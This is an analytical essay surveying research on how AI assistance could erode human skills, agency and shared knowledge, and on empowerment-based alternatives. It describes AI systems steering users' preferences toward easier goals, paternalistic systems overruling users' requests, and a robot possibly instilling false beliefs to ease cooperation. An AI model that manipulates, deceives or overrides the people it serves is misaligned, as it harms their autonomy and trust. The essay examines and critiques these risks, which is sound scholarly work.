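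*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a weakened society would still have the hazardous technologies that more capable generations had built. It recommends tracking agreed measures such as attention span, numeracy and working memory to detect any decline. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares the end point to a conservatorship, in which a legal guardian makes a person's decisions.

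Russell doesn't think enfeeblement is inevitable. He told Maciej Chojnowski in an interview that people might develop a culture in which everyone learns for its own sake, though he doubted that this was the most likely outcome. In another interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he addresses whether machines that satisfy human preferences would eliminate human autonomy. He says people don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a machine that served their preferences properly would take this into account. That is reasonable, but people's short-term and long-term preferences can conflict. A student might want an answer tonight and also want to be a competent engineer in ten years. A machine that withholds the answer for the sake of the second wish has started to act paternalistically.

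*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* agrees with Russell that the remedy must be partly cultural. Unlike him, it argues that the main danger is people losing the ability to find out what matters to them, commit to it and coordinate around it. That would be a loss of agency more than of skill, and a numeracy test wouldn't detect it.

### People have always given up skills

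In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that the printing press, the telephone and the internet prompted similar fears. In their view, writing extended memory, printing spread knowledge, and calculators raised the demands on mathematicians. They conclude that so many failed predictions should make people doubt the next one.

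This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Socrates was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less, and wrong about how much this mattered. More importantly, people who gave up a skill have mostly left it to other people. City dwellers who can't grow wheat depend on farmers, who can teach others and notice when the soil is failing. Plenty of people still understand arithmetic well enough to build a calculator and recognise an absurd answer. Kallel and El Louadi themselves suggest that agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks by itself) may differ in kind from earlier tools, because it can replace reasoning, while earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted the results. If it replaces reasoning for everybody, there may eventually be nobody left who understands a particular job.

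*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that delegation becomes an existential problem only if people permanently lose the means of revising the arrangement, not whenever an AI does something that people used to do. The offloading objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that every lost skill is a harm, but a much weaker reply to the claim that a society needs some people who can check the machines and manage without them.

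Experiments can measure whether individuals lose skills when they use AI, but would probably miss the losses predicted in the next two arguments, because in both cases the AI does exactly what its users want.

### An AI that changes what people want

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this is the wrong aim, even if a system achieves it perfectly. A person's upbringing and friends help shape her intentions, and so will an AI that advises her every day. If training rewards the AI for satisfying her, it can either get better at achieving her goals or steer her towards easier ones. Mitelut and colleagues expect powerful systems to end up steering people, because people with simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy.

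A person whose choices are managed by an AI may not notice her options shrinking. Mitelut and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people feel in control of an action when its result matches what they predicted or intended. This feeling helps a person tell whether she or somebody else moved her arm, but not where her goal came from. She could therefore still feel in charge and approve of everything the AI does.

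Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulations. In the first, a simulated person chooses at random among four options, 10,000 times. The options pay 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 on average. An AI watches and estimates each option's value by *temporal-difference learning*, which here means moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Although no option is better on average, the AI's estimate is highest for the four options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively.

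This bias is an artefact of the learning method. A win on the 1% option raises the AI's estimate by about 10. The estimate then falls below 1 within about 22 more tries, but the next win takes 100 tries on average. An AI that averaged over the whole history would eventually rate the options almost equally. Mitelut and colleagues accept that fixes exist, but say their point is that bias arises even when the AI knows exactly what the person values.

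In the later simulations, the person's valuations could change. When they only drifted at random, as if under social influence, she kept using all four options. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the option it rated highest, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value to her. Although each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, she ended up choosing a single option. She also did better by her own standards, collecting more reward than she had without the AI. An AI that knew only her original valuations still narrowed her choices, though less severely.

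A rough calculation shows how such a weak nudge can decide the outcome. Suppose each random influence moves an option's value up or down by 1. Most of these moves cancel out, so after 10,000 steps the value is typically about 100 away from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 that always favours the same option adds up to 50 over the same 10,000 steps, which is enough to affect which option ends up ahead. And the further an option gets ahead, the more consistently the AI recommends it.

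This works only if nothing pulls the person's tastes back toward where they started. Suppose she gets bored with whatever she does all the time, so that each value returns 1% of the way to its starting point at every step. The nudges then never add up to more than 0.5, while the random swings are about 7, so the AI makes almost no difference. Mitelut and colleagues don't test this case. They also build the nudge into the simulation instead of letting an AI discover that changing the person is useful. Their result shows what can happen if recommendations keep pushing tastes in one direction, but it is much weaker evidence for their claim that AI systems will converge on this strategy.

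Their remedy is to score agency separately from everything else the AI is trying to achieve. Let $f(g_i)$ be the value of a goal $g_i$ for a person's long-term well-being, taking into account whether she could actually achieve it. Her agency at time $t$ is the sum over all the goals open to her,

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t}),$$

and the AI should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\text{expected approval of } a \;+\; \sum_i U_i\, f(g_{i,t+1}).$$

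Here $U_i$ is 1 if the action leaves goal $i$ at least as valuable as before, and a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ if it doesn't. The penalty is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another. The full version also sums over everyone else the action affects.

As written, the formula doesn't do this. Suppose someone has four goals worth 10 each, and an action would raise one of them to 50 and abolish the other three. An abolished goal is worth zero, and multiplying zero by a penalty factor still gives zero. The agency score rises from 40 to 50, so the AI goes ahead. An easy fix is to subtract a penalty proportional to the value lost. If the penalty equals the loss, the action scores 50 − 30 = 20, which is below 40, so the AI leaves the goals alone. In their last simulation, Mitelut and colleagues used a cruder safeguard, a hard limit on how far the AI could shift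 the value of any option, and the person's choices stayed varied.

Russell might reply that a separate score is unnecessary because people already prefer not to be enfeebled. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They don't want agency to depend on what people intend, even in the long run, because the AI may be changing those intentions.

They admit that their proposal doesn't explain how to make an AI pursue any goal faithfully, and that calculating an action's effects on everybody's future options may be intractable. They suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. They also concede that the extra computation would slow AI's progress, and that drives such as hunger are harder to reshape than social goals.

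Their remedy also creates a problem of paternalism. They hold that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge which actions preserve agency, because people can't foresee the consequences. Such a system might refuse a couple's request to take over their finances because doing so would leave them with fewer options later. It would overrule the couple to protect their agency, and they would depend on it to judge what their agency requires.

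### How good advice could use up shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a purely theoretical working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (February 2026), describes a loss that no individual can prevent. The AI in their model gives accurate advice, and everyone who uses it benefits immediately.

Good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs *general knowledge*, such as what a bond is and how markets behave, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as how much risk she can bear. Acemoglu and colleagues model the two as complements, so more of one makes the other more useful. They also assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

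The same effort often gives people both knowledge specific to their own problem and general knowledge that others could use. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that would help other engineers if she wrote it up. She works mainly for the repair, since the write-up would mostly benefit strangers. If an AI supplies the repair, she saves the effort and is better off, but nobody writes anything up. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear, so a community that stops adding to it will gradually lose it.

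Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its *precision*, the inverse of the variance of an estimate. Let $X_t$ be the precision of the community's general knowledge and $Y$ the precision of one person's knowledge of her own situation. Let $P(\cdot)$ be the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to the truth. In the simplest version, she succeeds only if both estimates are close enough. If she makes an effort $e$, her expected payoff is

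$$P(X_t)\,P(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A .$$

The term $e^\alpha/\alpha$ is the cost of effort. Her knowledge of her own situation comes from what she would know anyway ($1/\sigma^2$), from her effort, which yields $\lambda_I$ per unit, and from AI advice with precision $\tau_A$. She increases her effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brought in:

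$$\lambda_I\, P(X_t)\, P'(Y) = e^{\alpha - 1}.$$

More general knowledge raises the left-hand side, so she works harder. Better AI raises $Y$, and because each extra unit of precision helps less than the one before, the left-hand side falls and she works less. The shared stock then changes according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2 ,$$

where $I$ is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, $\lambda_G$ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast the world changes. Each person is too small a part of the community to affect $X$ noticeably, so she ignores her contribution to it.

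The outcome depends on $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, the *elasticity* of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when its benefit falls. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the benefit cuts effort by about a third. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but never to zero. If it is above 4, zero becomes a stable resting point, which Acemoglu and colleagues call *knowledge collapse*. As long as the AI isn't too accurate, there is also a resting point with high knowledge.

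The threshold of 4 comes from how the equations behave when little knowledge is left. Maintaining a very small stock of knowledge, $X$, takes effort proportional to $X^2$. The effort people make is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, because $P(X)$ shrinks like $\sqrt{X}$. When $\varepsilon$ is above 4, the effort people make shrinks faster than the effort needed as $X$ falls, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

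### A simplified version in numbers

With $\Sigma^2 = 1$, the stock $X$ can never exceed 1. The community's total contribution is $E = \lambda_G I e$, and keeping the stock at $X$ requires $E = X^2/(1-X)$. If the elasticity is 6 and people contribute $E = kX^3$, where $k$ falls as the AI improves, the stock holds steady at zero and wherever $X(1-X) = 1/k$. The cubic rule is a simplification that is accurate only for small stocks, and the values of $k$ are invented.

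| AI advice | $k$ | Tipping point | High-knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Modest | 5 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Good | 4.2 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Very accurate | 3 | None | None (the stock falls to zero) |

If a community starts above the tipping point, its knowledge moves to the high level, and if it starts below, its knowledge falls to zero. As the AI improves, the tipping point and the high level move closer together until they meet at 0.5, when $k = 4$. With any better AI, the community's knowledge falls to zero wherever it starts.

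The fall can be slow. With $k = 3$, a community that starts at 0.80 still has 0.50 after five cohorts (the model's generations of decision-makers) and 0.35 after ten. If a regulator then withdrew the AI, $k$ would return to 6.25 and the community would recover, because 0.35 is above the original tipping point of 0.20. After 17 cohorts the stock drops below 0.20, and the community would no longer recover if the AI were withdrawn.

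The size of the effect depends heavily on the elasticity. An AI that lowers $k$ from 6.25 to 3 reduces the payoff from a given effort by only about 12%. With an elasticity of 2 and the same starting $k$, that reduction in payoff would lower the stock from 0.86 to 0.83.

Better AI can raise welfare before it lowers it. Suppose an AI raises the chance that people judge their own situation correctly from 60% to 80%, while the chance that their general knowledge is right falls from 90% to 85%. Their chance of success rises from 54% to 68%. If a still better AI raises the chance of judging their situation correctly to 90%, but the chance that their general knowledge is right falls to 60%, their chance of success returns to 54%. (These numbers are also invented, and they ignore the effort that people save.) Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, there is a single best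 level of accuracy, beyond which any improvement reduces long-run welfare.

They therefore propose that a regulator add noise to the AI's recommendations. If knowledge has fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress all recommendations until knowledge recovers, then permit them up to a permanent cap. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the cap a "sweet spot".

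The best level of precision may be close to the level that triggers complete collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, as the community becomes very large, the best precision approaches a fraction $1/\alpha$ of the precision that triggers collapse. Such a collapse requires $\alpha$ to be below 1.25, so that fraction is more than 80%. A regulator who aimed for the optimum and overshot by a quarter would cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

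### Would people really stop learning?

Kallel and El Louadi complain that popular summaries present the collapse as a mathematical certainty, when it follows only if effort is elastic enough. Nobody has measured this elasticity, which the two expect to vary a lot. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they won't abandon their training just because a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, noting that years of compulsory medical training make effort less elastic. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, AI would erode collective knowledge in such professions without eliminating it.

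Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a looser link between effort and general knowledge. Suppose someone's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to $e^\beta$ instead of $e$, with $\beta$ below 1, so that even a little effort contributes a fair amount. Collapse then requires an elasticity above $4/\beta$. With $\beta = 1/2$ the threshold is 8, which means a 10% fall in the payoff would have to cut effort by more than half. Some people may respond that strongly when a chatbot can do their homework, but it seems unlikely that a whole profession would.

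The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions on the site fell by roughly a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model's account of the engineer who no longer writes anything up. But some of the reasoning may have moved into private chats and company documents, and a drop in questions doesn't measure the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating how contributions respond as different firms adopt AI at different times, though they admit this would capture only short-run changes in visible contributions.

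They also propose a test for fields past the tipping point, where they expect the AI's recommendations themselves to get worse. That prediction fits their own version of the model better than the original by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the AI's precision stays constant and people's ability to use its advice declines. In the original model, a field could therefore collapse while the AI's accuracy scores remained excellent.

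### Other sources of knowledge

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people who pass on knowledge. In the model, everyone in a cohort is identical, lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. Robbins argues that real communities include older experts whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on, and that AI doesn't remove their reason for doing so. She cites research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that roughly a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Robbins concludes that even a few older experts would keep adding to general knowledge after novices had stopped, so it could never fall to zero.

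Robbins is right about the algebra, and Acemoglu and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result for *synthetic data*, knowledge that AI generates without human effort. Kallel and El Louadi call the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge the model's most vulnerable, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Their criticism applies only to the baseline model. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a constant inflow of synthetic data, total collapse no longer occurs, but more accurate advice still reduces both human effort and the stock of knowledge.

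In the simplified version, adding a constant 0.05 to the community's contribution in every period, whether from grandmothers or from AI, prevents a total loss. This inflow is less than 2% of the 3.2 that people contribute when the stock is at 0.80 and there is no AI. With very accurate AI ($k = 3$), it makes the stock settle at 0.31 instead of zero. That is still a severe loss, and keeping the stock at 0.80 would take an inflow of about 1.7, more than half of what everyone used to contribute. But 0.31 is high enough for the community to recover if it gives up the AI. A small group of dedicated experts could therefore keep the loss reversible.

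Today's senior engineers were once novices who learned by fixing their own bugs. If novices stop doing that, the steady supply of experts will run out a generation later. Robbins proposes paid positions for senior practitioners to audit and correct what AI systems produce. This would make better use of existing expertise, but someone would also have to pay novices to develop that expertise, even though a machine could do their work.

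Synthetic data doesn't have this problem, although it has others. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to work best where a machine can check its own results, as in games and formal proofs, and worse where checking is slow or expensive. Knowledge can also exist without people understanding it. In the model, a machine's discovery joins the shared stock once it becomes public. If machines made all the discoveries and people could follow them, the stock would stay high, but people might no longer be able to make discoveries themselves.

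The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge is also doubtful for more powerful forms of machine management. It is plausible when a patient or an investor has to interpret a recommendation, but much less so when a system manages the investments itself, because the user doesn't need to know what a bond is. If such a system kept learning about a changing world without human help, the user's returns could stay high while she and everyone she knew forgot how investing works. She would then depend on the system without suffering the loss of welfare that Acemoglu and colleagues predict.

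### Is capping accuracy a good remedy?

The main purpose of a cap on accuracy is to prevent each person's choices from harming others, which makes it more like a limit on pollution, though it may look like extreme paternalism because it gives people worse advice for the sake of their minds. It harms today's patients and investors, who get that worse advice. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare in the very long run, and a temporary ban doesn't reduce welfare on that measure, however long it lasts. In the simplified version, a community whose stock was 0.25 when it banned the AI would need 14 cohorts to get back above 0.70.

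Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce a cap. No developer has an incentive to make its product worse, and countries that lead in AI would have little interest in a treaty that limited it. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, and they would rather strengthen the ways people pool what they know.

Acemoglu and colleagues agree that better pooling always helps in their model, but it has to be very strong to offset highly accurate advice. Once a community is very large, each tenfold increase in its size adds only the same amount to the precision of advice it can tolerate. If the AI also improves pooling as it becomes more accurate, then with an elasticity of 6, each extra unit of precision would have to multiply the community's effective size by about 20 to keep general knowledge from vanishing as accuracy keeps rising.

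AI could also help people share more of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of an assistant that helps a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can use. Such tools increase what each unit of effort adds to the shared stock, without making anybody's advice worse. If they doubled that amount, $k$ would rise from 3 to 6 in the simplified version, and a community that hadn't yet fallen below 0.21 could settle at 0.79, almost where it was before the AI arrived.

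## The case for AI that builds people's abilities

Those who want AI to build people's abilities think far more of it could work like the assistant that helps a developer document her fix. They see dependence as a design failure and would fix it by building better systems, rather than by limiting good advice or putting a guardian in charge.

Developers who take this view need a definition of "strengthen" that they can test a product against. One attempt, from philosophy, builds on Sen's and Nussbaum's idea of capability. Another, from machine learning, expresses a person's influence over her own future as a number that a system can be designed to increase.

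### Real help and trivial help

A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but less so for someone whose legs are failing. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build a model around this kind of difference. What a person manages to do or be, $b$, depends on her resources $x$, her own characteristics $c$ (which include her skills), the society she lives in $s$, and the way she chooses to use what she has, $f$:

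$$b = f(x;\, s, c).$$

Her freedom, $Q$, is the set of all the lives she could achieve in this way. In some of these lives, she stays above a minimum on every basic capability, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list, which include bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. London and Heidari call this subset $Q^*$. Another subset, $M$, contains the lives that are best by her own considered values. She may have several aims that she can't measure on one scale, so a life belongs to $M$ if no other available life is at least as good for every aim and better for at least one.

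They give two necessary conditions for an AI system's interaction with her to be permissible:

- It must leave her at least one life in $Q^*$.
- For every life in $M$, it must leave her a life that is at least as good by her own values.

The couple with the mortgage and the credit card debt might care about a secure retirement and summer holidays abroad. Plan A scores 8 out of 10 for retirement and 3 for holidays, plan B scores 5 and 7, and plan C scores 4 and 5. C is worse than B on both counts, so $M$ contains only A and B. Removing C meets the second condition, but removing B violates it, no matter how confidently the system rates A as wiser, because no remaining plan scores 7 for holidays. If the system refinances the mortgage and this makes possible a plan D that scores 6 and 7, it can remove B without wronging the couple.

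London and Heidari also give two sufficient conditions for *meaningful benefit*. An interaction qualifies if it improves $Q^*$, as a system that plans supply routes after an earthquake might, or if it improves $M$, as plan D does. Adding an option alone isn't enough. For example, a voice-controlled speaker saves its owner from reaching for her phone, but for most people this doesn't make life better. Much of what companies advertise as empowering probably meets neither condition.

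The model permits some paternalism. In an example that London and Heidari adapt, a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards the downtown train, and his friend drags him off. The friend is justified because she knows what he would choose given his own values, he is missing a relevant fact, she has no time to tell him, and her method is proportionate. If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. The flat ban on the couple's payday loan would be unjustified because there would be time to inform them.

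London and Heidari think justified paternalism is rare, partly because outsiders often misjudge what a person values. Their clearest AI examples of it are systems people set up for themselves, such as software that stops someone from sending messages while drunk, or that cuts off scam calls to an older person who asked for this. They contrast these with a monitoring system someone installs in the home of an older relative who values privacy more than safety.

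The model is weak for judging dependence because it describes a single moment. Skills are part of $c$, which London and Heidari hold fixed, although they point out that people build skills over time by practising. The couple who hand over their accounts gain plan D today, which counts as a meaningful benefit. Ten years later, without the system, they might manage only a 4 for retirement and a 4 for holidays. London and Heidari do recognise that relying on a system for something vital makes its faults much more dangerous. A simple repair would be to apply their second condition twice, with the system on and with it off. The couple would pass only with the system on, because without it they would no longer have any plan as good as A or B.

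### Influence measured in bits

London and Heidari don't intend their criteria to be automated. Machine-learning researchers have mostly used a cruder idea called *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later situation.

The mathematics comes from communications engineering, where the *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry. Here the channel is the world. What goes in is a person's action $A$, and what comes out is the state $S'$ in which the world ends up:

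$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'), \qquad I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

$H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows her action, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference measures, in bits, how much her action determines the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways she could assign probabilities to her actions. These probabilities are used only to measure her situation, and the survey *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that even an agent driven by empowerment would not act according to the ones that give the maximum.

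Suppose a resident stands in a corridor with eight unlocked doors, each leading to a different room. Her choice determines which of eight states follows, so she has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of capacity. If a manager locks four of the doors, she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Halving her options removes one bit, and with a single door left she has none. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) states the general limit that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

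Now suppose the manager unlocks all eight doors but sends her to a random room whichever one she opens. She could still end up in any room, but her empowerment is 0 bits because her choice doesn't affect where she goes. Yudkowsky's AI that tops up a woman's earnings to exactly $1,000,000 similarly removes her influence over how much money she ends up with. Empowerment measures this loss of influence, which a count of possible outcomes would miss.

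### Assistants that don't guess what people want

In most research on assistive machines, the machine infers a person's goal and then helps with it, which goes badly when the inference is wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead train the assistant to raise the person's empowerment. If heavy objects block a hallway, they would rather a robot clear a path so the person can walk through than carry her past them.

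They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal square. The assistant could move blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Rival assistants kept a list of candidate goals and updated their guesses as the person moved. These are the results over 100 trials with the person boxed in at the centre of the grid:

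| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The guessing assistants failed by putting a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took almost twice as many steps as an assistant that guessed correctly. When the person started in a corner, the guessing assistants did much better, succeeding at least 90% of the time.

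Du and colleagues also tested an assistant with real people, who had to land a simulated spacecraft in a difficult video game. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they rewarded the assistant for making a wide variety of end states reachable. It learned to steady the craft, and the players landed successfully more often. This is good evidence that an assistant can help people without knowing their goals, but not that the players became better pilots, since a steadier craft is easier to land even if the player's skill hasn't improved.

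Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare a good assistant to a parent who enables a child to make decisions that matter, rather than choosing the best outcome for her. They extended the method to more complicated settings, including Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and report that it beat earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, raising empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward. One assumption is that people's desires are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. This assumption suits a grid where the goal could be any square, but people usually want some states, such as a dry kitchen, more often than others, such as a flooded one.

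Their version, *effective empowerment*, measures the influence a person's actual behaviour has, instead of the most she could have. This is easier to estimate from data, but it ignores options she never takes. If the resident always opens the same door, she scores 0 bits even with all eight unlocked, so the assistant could lock the other seven without lowering her score. Someone who has stopped exploring may most need those doors kept open.

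*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) proposes a method for language models that is closer to everyday software. A coding assistant learns to fill in only the predictable next part of a programmer's code. The training method selects the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. The assistant therefore writes the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

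This division of labour protects her agency well, because the machine stops when the next step depends on what she intends. Its effect on skill is less clear, because a novice may learn how loops work by typing them, even though an expert has nothing to learn from typing the same loop again.

### Options that nobody wants

A measure that ignores people's goals can also reward an assistant for giving them the wrong kind of influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a simple example. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot chooses which of two interfaces she uses.

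The first interface has seven switches that affect none of her goals, and it blocks every route to those goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives her eight options. Over three steps she can produce $8^3 = 512$ different histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. The second interface disables the switches but lets her reach any one of four goals at any of three steps, or do nothing throughout. That makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the first interface, which leaves her unable to get anything she wants.

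A pension app could do much the same by offering 500 colour schemes but no way to change the retirement date. The gap can also grow without limit, because more switches and more time add more bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This ignores the useless switches, but it doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Suppose an interface with two buttons gives people what they ask for 90% of the time and otherwise gives them nothing. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wiring so that each button delivers what the other one should, people never get what they asked for, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because the outcome identifies the request just as well. People could learn to press the other button, but the score would give a robot no reason to tell them.

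Those interfaces are extreme by design. In 50,000 random situations without such traps, the two measures usually rose and fell together, but the same situation out of 50 scored highest on both only 57.8% of the time. An assistant that maximizes one measure may therefore choose quite differently from an assistant that maximizes the other.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back in without asking the machine to guess which one a person has. For each goal $g$ on a list of things that somebody might want, let $C_g$ be the chance that she would reach it if she tried. Her power is

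$$W = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2 .$$

If she can reach eight goals for certain, she has 3 bits, and if she can reach four, she has 2, as in the corridor. Squaring the chances favours reliability, so two certain goals give her $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, while four goals that each depend on a coin toss give her $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$.

Researchers tested this approach on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. They rewarded the robot only for increasing her power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of her way. Supporters of the approach want exactly this behaviour, although a grid with one person and one door is far simpler than a pension system.

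The measure also gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons and sticking to the labels. People can achieve more when they know how a machine will respond, and Yudkowsky prefers stable rules for a similar reason. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible.

It would also limit how many options it offers, because people make mistakes when they have too many. In the model, someone choosing among $k$ options picks the one she wants with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses. The best menu has about $e^{\beta}-1$ options, or roughly six if the resident has $\beta = 2$. If the robot locks two of eight doors, her chance of picking the right one rises from 51% to 60%, and her power rises from 1.08 to 1.09 bits.

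This gain is tiny, and the robot could do far better by teaching her. If lessons raised $\beta$ to 4, she would pick correctly 89% of the time among all eight doors and have 2.65 bits. Heitzig and Potham note that their measure rewards a robot for bringing people into situations where they choose more reliably. They suspect that such a robot would teach useful skills, though they call this an intuition. But the robot would score even higher by serving her. If it asked where she wanted to go and carried her there without fail, she would have the full 3 bits, even if she forgot how to open a door.

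The method also depends on how the goals are listed, because the useless switches lose their value only if nobody lists "switch 5 is on" as something a person might want. Heitzig and Potham require the list to cover every possible state of the world, but a single entry can group many states together. Whoever decides how finely to divide the states therefore decides which kinds of influence count. This gives them much less power than choosing people's goals would, but it still requires some of the judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

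### When help for one person harms another

The assistant in Du and colleagues' grid can push a block onto any adjacent free square. If a second person lived on the grid, that square might be her only way out, but an assistant that counts only its own user's options would not take this into account. One person's assistant could reduce another person's options in the same way whenever people compete for something scarce, such as a flat or a school place, and each has an assistant working to widen their choices.

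*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the original measure doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. Heitzig and Potham address this by summing people's power in a way that gives the most weight to those with the least. In the simplest version, someone who can reach $n$ goals for certain contributes $-1/n$ to the total. Cutting a person from two options to one therefore lowers the total by half a point. However many options the robot gives another person who starts with two, the total rises by less than half a point, so no benefit to her alone can justify leaving someone else with only one.

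Benefits to several people can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. If the robot raises two people from two options to five, each adds 0.3, and the total of 0.6 outweighs the half point lost. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show how to strengthen the protection by adjusting a parameter. At a setting of 3, for example, removing one person's last choice is justified only if at least eight others gain. Heitzig and Potham present these protections as minimal individual rights, but a right that gains to enough other people can outweigh is weaker than what most people mean by the word.

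They also leave open how much one person's options affect another's power, which matters a lot in politics. An employer with many options may use some of them to restrict her workers. They also admit that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this made cooperation easier. People deceived in this way might achieve more of their goals, but they would be poorly placed to govern themselves.

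### Measuring what people can do alone

All these measures score a person together with whatever help she has, so someone who can do little on her own scores high if she has a powerful machine. That is fair for a measure of capability, but a high score is weak evidence of skill.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it will, with some small probability, turn into a machine that acts at random or even works against people. It then has a reason to prepare them. Suppose the resident can reach eight rooms if the robot carries her but only one if it fails, whereas with lessons she could reach six with its help and four without. Using the same simple scoring, teaching is better if the chance of failure, $q$, satisfies

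$$\frac{1-q}{6} + \frac{q}{4} \;<\; \frac{1-q}{8} + q,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 1/19, or about 5%. A robot that looked only one step ahead and was 99% reliable would carry her. Looking further ahead changes this. If the robot has a 1% chance each year of failing permanently, the chance that it has failed passes 5% in the sixth year, so a patient robot has a reason to teach even though it is quite reliable.

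But people have reasons to keep their skills even if the machine never breaks down. The couple's provider tripled its fee while the system was working perfectly. They could have seen the risk from a score for what they could do alone. The gap between their scores with and without the system shows how much ability they would lose by leaving it. Deskilling is a fall in the score without the system. Someone who uses a satellite map to cross a desert may have a large gap without having lost any skill.

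Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a calculation that could help. Suppose users pursue $N$ possible goals, a fraction $\bar P$ of their attempts succeed, and a typical outcome satisfies $\bar K$ of the goals, whether anyone was pursuing them or not. Then goal revelation is at least

$$\bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K / N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2 \frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

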